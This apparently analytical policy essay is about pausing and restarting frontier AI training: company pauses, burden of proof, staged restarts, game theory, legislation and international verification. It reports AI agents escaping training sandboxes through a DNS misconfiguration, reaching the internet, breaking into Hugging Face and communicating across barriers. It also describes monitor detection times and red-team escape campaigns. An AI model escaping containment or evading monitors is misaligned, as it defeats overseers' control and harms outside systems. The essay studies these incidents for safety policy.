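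Anthropic revealed its summer pause at the end of August. Nolan (2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the two incidents, one of which was the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. The November delay has an end date, but its exit condition is no more precise than that of the summer pause. According to Mint, Amodei may extend the delay beyond January if he is not happy with progress on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it made the decision to delay independently of any security incident. Without a particular failure to repair, it is harder to judge when the delay should end.

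Much work continued during every pause. In August OpenAI kept running small experiments and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. During the September halt, customers kept their access and OpenAI still used teams of AI agents to attack its own sandboxes. Anthropic's summer pause covered only the riskier training environments. Anthropic can continue post-training its existing models while it delays pretraining. The pauses therefore set the companies back by less time than the pauses lasted.

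### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI's wider halt began on 20 September, 23 days after it had restarted its largest run. During training, an agent used a configuration error in the domain name system, the internet's address book, to get online and query a public chatbot. (According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, this happened on 2 September, but that doesn't fit the 11-day pause.)

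The escape suggests that OpenAI's evidence in August had been too weak. OpenAI had said it was designing its controls so that no single compromise could give a workload unauthorised internet access, but a single misconfiguration then gave one that access. OpenAI was still introducing those controls in August, so they may not yet have covered this run, but that would mean OpenAI restarted before finishing the repairs.

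OpenAI's monitoring worked better. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, the new monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have given staff ample time to stop them. The replay is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an attack its designers have never seen, or one that takes ten minutes.

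OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It based the decision mainly on a campaign in which teams of agents tried to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training.

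This is much better evidence than a finished list of repairs, because the agents were looking for flaws that nobody had listed. But finding so many in 11 days suggests there were more. OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

Outsiders could not check the evidence before training restarted. OpenAI published its account on 23 October, 22 days after the pause ended. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported the flaws they had found in their own review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

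On balance, the evidence supports restarting under close monitoring and without internet access. It doesn't show that a sandbox alone would contain a frontier model, and OpenAI said in November that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company could have had an outside evaluator repeat the escape tests before 1 October, which would have taken perhaps another week or two.

### Who has to prove what

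Suppose Heron may restart only if the risk of an attack is at most 1%, and the best estimates range from 0.2% to 3%. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Heron stays paused if the developer must prove that the run is safe, because the risk could be as high as 3%, but it can restart if a regulator must prove that the run is dangerous, because the risk could be as low as 0.2%.

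The burden of proof also affects how much people learn. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for tests that narrow the range, while one that can resume unless someone proves danger may prefer to leave it wide. The developer has the model, the logs and the engineers, so it can produce evidence far more cheaply than anyone else.

OpenAI's statements differ on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop when proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", so someone must first identify the risk. Amodei similarly writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. However, OpenAI says developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits also requires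 companies to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

OpenAI already places the burden of proof on those who want to continue when a monitor raises its highest-priority alert. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is easy to accept because an hour-long pause costs little. Applying it to a month-long halt of a company's main training run would cost much more.

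The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks OpenAI wrongly assumes that reinforcement learning must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should instead guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and should train only if it can keep that guarantee. Nobody could meet this condition for ending a pause if it were taken literally. Mowshowitz takes a more practical view. He would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could afford to pay for all of it and did so, but not if the damage might be catastrophic.

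The burden of proof could depend on how much harm the restarted run might cause. A developer restarting a run that might at worst crash a supplier's website could rely on repairs and insurance. If the run might produce a model able to attack thousands of well-protected networks, the developer should first have to prove that the risk is below the limit.

### Restarting in stages

A developer can lift a pause in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way of executing code fairly quickly, then considered each workload separately. OpenAI later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research".

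Heron's developer might restart in this order:

1. Safety tests in full isolation, to find out why Heron escaped.
2. Short training runs on text tasks, without tools.
3. A run with tools, at a tenth of the planned size and with no internet access.
4. The full run, with the monitor able to stop it.

Each stage produces evidence for the next, so the developer doesn't have to predict everything while work is stopped. Staff also return to useful work sooner, which reduces the pressure to end the whole pause early. But the stages require extra monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August that its new system needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

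However, OpenAI's guidelines warn about complex behaviour that emerges only at higher levels of capability, so a clean run at a tenth of the size is fairly weak evidence about the full run. The developer should repeat its tests several times during the last stage instead of relying on the results from the third.

Restarting in stages also makes it unclear when a pause has ended. By mid-August OpenAI could truthfully say its two-week pause was over, while its largest run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. A company could exploit this by restarting one small piece at a time until nothing was still paused. To prevent that, it should publish a short list of what has stopped, what has resumed and the evidence for resuming it, and update the list at each stage.

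### Expiry dates and unclear evidence

An expiry date stops a pause from gradually becoming permanent. Anthropic's January date does this to some extent, since the company will have to either start pretraining or explain a longer delay. But if work restarts automatically when the date arrives, the developer can simply wait. A review date is safer because the pause continues unless the judge decides to end it. On that date, the judge must look at the evidence and give reasons for continuing or ending the pause.

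Permission to train works better if it expires automatically, because an approval without an end date would eventually cover a version of the model that nobody had examined. A developer might get approval for 30 days, or until its model's score on hacking tests has risen by a fixed amount, whichever comes first. To renew it, the developer would have to update its safety case with results from the newest version.

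Sometimes further tests leave the picture as unclear as before. Heron might behave perfectly while showing in half its answers that it suspects a test. Repeating the same test would add little, and the developer has better options:

- It can make the claim easier to prove. If nobody can show that Heron is safe with network tools, the developer might still be able to show that it is safe without them.
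- It can ask an evaluator who took no part in the first tests to design new ones.
- It can go back to a version saved before the misbehaviour appeared and train again with different rewards.

OpenAI chose something like the last option for GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave up on releasing the model but hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Going back is harder if other models have learned from the faulty one. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track everywhere a model's output has been used, such as in training data or in grading answers, so that they can remove the effects. If Heron had graded answers for two other models, the developer would need to examine those models too before restarting their training.

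## Holding companies to the conditions

A developer can adopt a precise trigger and a fair exit test and still have a strong reason to ignore both, because its competitors may continue while it waits. In a simple game that illustrates this problem, two companies each choose to pause or race. Each cell lists company A's payoff, then company B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
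| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing gets A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose a company that races while it is supposed to pause has a chance *q* of being caught and then loses *F* points. Pausing is the better choice if

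3 > 4 − *qF* when the other company pauses, and

0 > 1 − *qF* when the other company races.

Both conditions reduce to *qF* > 1, where *q* is the chance that inspectors catch a company cheating and *F* is the penalty. The penalty has to exceed 2 points if they would catch cheating half the time, and 20 points if they would catch it only one time in 20. Twenty points is five times what a company gains by racing alone and may be more than it could pay.

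The game leaves out the fact that companies make this choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating by racing from then on. A company that cheats would gain one point now and lose two in every later round. That is enough to deter cheating if the other company notices and each round has more than a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But a company that expects the winner of the next round to dominate the industry has little reason to care about later rounds.

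Pausing can also bring rewards. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and the rest copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. If such benefits were worth more than a point, companies would no longer gain by racing. Mowshowitz replies that this works well only if Anthropic also stays near the front, which pushes everyone to go faster.

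The largest omission is the public, since the payoffs cover only the companies' own gains and losses, while people outside the companies would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model. Two companies might therefore be content to race even when everyone else would want them to stop.

### What a company's own promise is worth

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats halting deployment and halting development as separate commitments. A company that commits only to halting deployment can keep training a dangerous model and use it internally.

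In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could already have had much better policies.

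Stelling and colleagues think a company that can't reach the required level of safeguards should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. Most of the policies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and did not make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Because the policies were this vague, an outsider could seldom have shown that a company had broken its promise.

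Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. If each lowers its safeguards to match the others, all of them can become less safe without breaking their policies.

These scores measure what companies had written, not what they did, and they involve judgement. OpenAI, for instance, did stop training twice in 2026. Precise wording also increases a company's legal risk, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, and a vague promise is harder to violate. Even the maximum fine is too small to enforce a pause. If one point in the game were worth $100 million, that fine would be a hundredth of a point, and pausing would not be the better choice even if detection were certain.

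Anthropic had the highest score, but in February 2026 it removed its pledge to stop training unilaterally when its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe. This matches the outcome in the game where one company pauses and gets nothing, except that Anthropic claims the public loses too, because less careful developers take over.

That is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, but a weaker one for dropping the pledge, since Anthropic could have promised to stop whenever named competitors did the same, and invited them to sign. Anthropic's pauses in November show that it will still accept some disadvantage from stopping, but those pauses were voluntary.

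Not all of Anthropic's competitors followed its example. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, the weeks in which Anthropic was supposed to begin pretraining but didn't.

### Agreements between companies

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a way for developers to stop together. It has five steps:

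1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same for similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

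During the pause, all the developers would also limit access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level is roughly the sort of result that would have started the process, and Anthropic and Google would then have had to check whether their own models were similar enough to require a pause. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" open, and companies would probably argue about it more than anything else.

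They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who checks that companies pause | Who decides when they may resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Profit can outweigh public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | Antitrust law; a company can pay the penalty and continue |
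| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor | Companies must trust one body with great power over them |
| Required pausing | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator, on an auditor's advice | Usually needs a new law |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor to the other versions that need no legislation. One organisation applies the same tests to every company, so none can pass by choosing easier ones. With several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since everyone ahead of it would have to stop while it caught up.

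In 2023, only one organisation, ARC Evals, was thought capable of acting as a mutual auditor. It has since become METR, and by late 2026 it was working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has some of the access a mutual auditor would need but none of the authority, because neither company's published terms require that company to stop when METR finds a danger in the other's model.

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because cartels do that to raise prices, and a pausing agreement could look similar whatever its purpose. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That may help, but courts have sometimes found that competitors who coordinated through a common partner had in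 effect agreed with one another. A narrow exemption from Congress would be safer. It could cover pauses that an independent auditor triggers, but not any discussion of prices or customers.

The closest thing to an industry agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make it easier to detect when a company breaks its commitments, since an auditor may notice, but none of them would stop a training run. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment rather than a fine.

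Amodei welcomed the Accord but does not think such commitments are enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk.

OpenAI's November proposal for common capability limits relies more on the companies, and OpenAI has not said what role governments would play. Starting this way has some merit, because the companies know the technology best and can agree on a test faster than a legislature can. But without government involvement, companies would face no penalty for breaking the limits, and the limits might also conflict with antitrust law.

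### The power to block

A regulator that can force a racing company to pause can deter racing with a smaller penalty than one that can only impose fines. A company caught racing loses the point it hoped to gain as well as the penalty *F*, so pausing is better when *q*(1 + *F*) > 1. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed only 1 point instead of 2. But if the regulator restores the pause and imposes no penalty, a company loses nothing by trying to race, so racing is still the better choice unless detection is certain.

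The European Union already has part of this power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its turnover. The Commission can also make commitments legally binding if a developer offers them during talks, which could turn a vague promise to pause into a rule with a penalty.

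These powers apply to the European market. If Heron's American developer kept the model out of Europe and used it only for its own research, the Commission would have difficulty stopping it. Britain has even less power, because its AI Security Institute can't block models and tests them by agreement with the companies.

Amodei's five principles for American law would go further:

| Principle | What it would require | Can the government block a model? |
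|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when training or internal use of a frontier model begins, and disclosure of serious incidents | Not by itself |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Yes: training, internal use and release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Not by itself |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successors | An agency could extend the wait |
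| Pacing | Safety standards that rise with capability | Yes: training and deployment |

The second and fifth principles would make a conditional pause compulsory, and the others would mostly help the government find out when one is needed. In June, Amodei had asked only for a power to prevent or reverse deployment, limited to the four catastrophic risks that his mandatory tests would cover (InfoCom, *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου*, 2026). By November he wanted that power to cover training too.

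According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Lawsuits add to the penalty for racing, but only after somebody has been hurt, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

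Casar and Sanders, who want superintelligence banned outright, think slowing down is not enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". That overlooks regulators' power to block, but it would be accurate if they rarely used it. A ban needs detection and penalties as much as a conditional pause does. Its supporters propose the stronger penalty, since their bill threatens individuals with prison, which an executive can't treat as a business expense.

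### Who might abuse it

A government with the power to stop dangerous models could use it against a company it dislikes. Suppose the head of Heron's developer criticises the president, and officials then find that Heron poses an unacceptable risk. If they keep the evidence secret, outsiders can't tell whether they acted because of the risk or the criticism. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and in June he asked for guarantees against political favouritism.

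A law could make those words more specific by requiring officials to publish a finding and apply the same test to competing models. A block would expire after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel that had seen the evidence confirmed it, and the developer could appeal to a court. The model would stay paused during the appeal, since a company could otherwise keep training for months by challenging every order.

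Other critics fear the companies more than the government. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of rules and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Le Pogam, the start-up founder quoted earlier, expects established developers to write the rules and shut out everyone behind them.

The cost argument has some force. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of its revenue on it, while one with $200 million spends 25%. A high threshold protects most small firms, because few of them train frontier models. The threshold doesn't help a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, so a regulator could pay for that company's first audits with fees from the largest developers.

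Anthropic's lobbying strengthens the suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has said that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's response to the bills of 2027 will show whether Bullock's prediction is right.

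### The bills in Congress

At the start of December 2026, no federal law gave the American government a general power to pause frontier AI. The bill closest to providing one was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill.

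The emergency power described in a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding.

This power covers the right activities, including internal use, but its trigger is much narrower than Amodei's. The bill's text (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves the Secretary to decide how near a danger has to be. If Heron's filter had failed its tests and an attack was likely within a year but not this month, Amodei's plan would let the government keep Heron off the market until the filter worked, while under the FRONTIER Act the government might have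 to wait until the attack was closer. The company could also continue by default until the Secretary acted.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several alternatives. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Khanna's prohibition would apply before any disaster occurred, but a court would first have to decide what "capable of" means.

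Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes.

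President Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that this much bipartisan support was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Conservatives have been slow to support Amodei, though, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported little enthusiasm for his proposals outside Anthropic.

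### Whether states may go further

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws.

The original FRONTIER Act came close to setting a ceiling, because it would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main ways for a state to find out that a company has broken a promise. A weak federal law with a ceiling could therefore make broken promises less likely to be detected. Trahan's outline of 19 November replaces the ceiling with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A state law that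 requires faster reports but covers fewer incidents could be judged more or less protective than the federal one.

Companies have a reasonable case for one set of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is of little use in judging rules for a handful of frontier developers.

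A pause rule is better suited to a uniform national standard than most AI laws, because a company that stopped a training run in California could defeat the purpose by continuing it in Texas. But uniformity helps only if the national rule is strong. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the length of the preemption, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". If the length of task that models can do doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in three years.

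Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

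### Verifying a pause with China

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China could catch up. In the game, a law that binds only American companies puts the country in the position of the player who pauses alone. This concern is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. He proposes slowing China as well by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft. A larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful.

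The administration's own policy has been less consistent. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Even so, a government that fears losing its lead weakens its case when it lets its rival buy chips that would help it catch up.

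The alternative is for both countries to pause, and each would need evidence that the other had really done so. Inspectors would have to do at least four things:

- **Count the chips.** Each country would declare its advanced chips and their locations, and inspectors would compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records.
- **Look for hidden sites.** Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites and power records can help to find them.
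- **Check what declared chips are doing.** Inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving customers, perhaps by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data.
- **Protect secrets.** They would need to confirm all this without learning how either country's models work.

The fewer chips a forbidden run needs, the more complete the inspectors' count has to be. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so a developer could finish it in 90 days with about 32,000 chips, or in a year with about 8,000. If China had 880,000 such chips, inspectors who accounted for 96% of them would still have missed enough for the 90-day run. They would have to account for more than 99% to rule out the year-long run.

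The task also gets harder over time. If the computing power needed keeps halving every eight months, as in the estimate cited earlier, after 16 months a developer could match the model in 90 days with only 8,000 chips. A long pause would therefore need a falling limit on undeclared chips.

Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the Commerce Department tried to close with an interim rule in November. The chips may therefore be outside China, and verification would need cooperation from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where neither the United States nor China could simply send inspectors.

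Penalties are harder to impose on countries than on companies, since no court could fine China or the United States for breaking a pause agreement. Each could threaten trade sanctions, but the most credible threat is to resume AI development. That can work if a country catches cheating early, but if the other country has already finished its model, the one that kept to the agreement will be behind when it resumes.

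In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks political will for restraint could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, though he is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within one country. The AI Futures Project's plan for the coming years put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now says it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Domestic rules would at least give inspectors practice. An American regulator that had learned to confirm a pause at one company's data centres would know which records to ask for in China, and Chinese officials could see what the same inspection would reveal about their own data centres.

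The timing of inspections would matter as much as their thoroughness. If inspectors visited every six months, a developer could start a 90-day run just after one visit and finish it about three months before the next.
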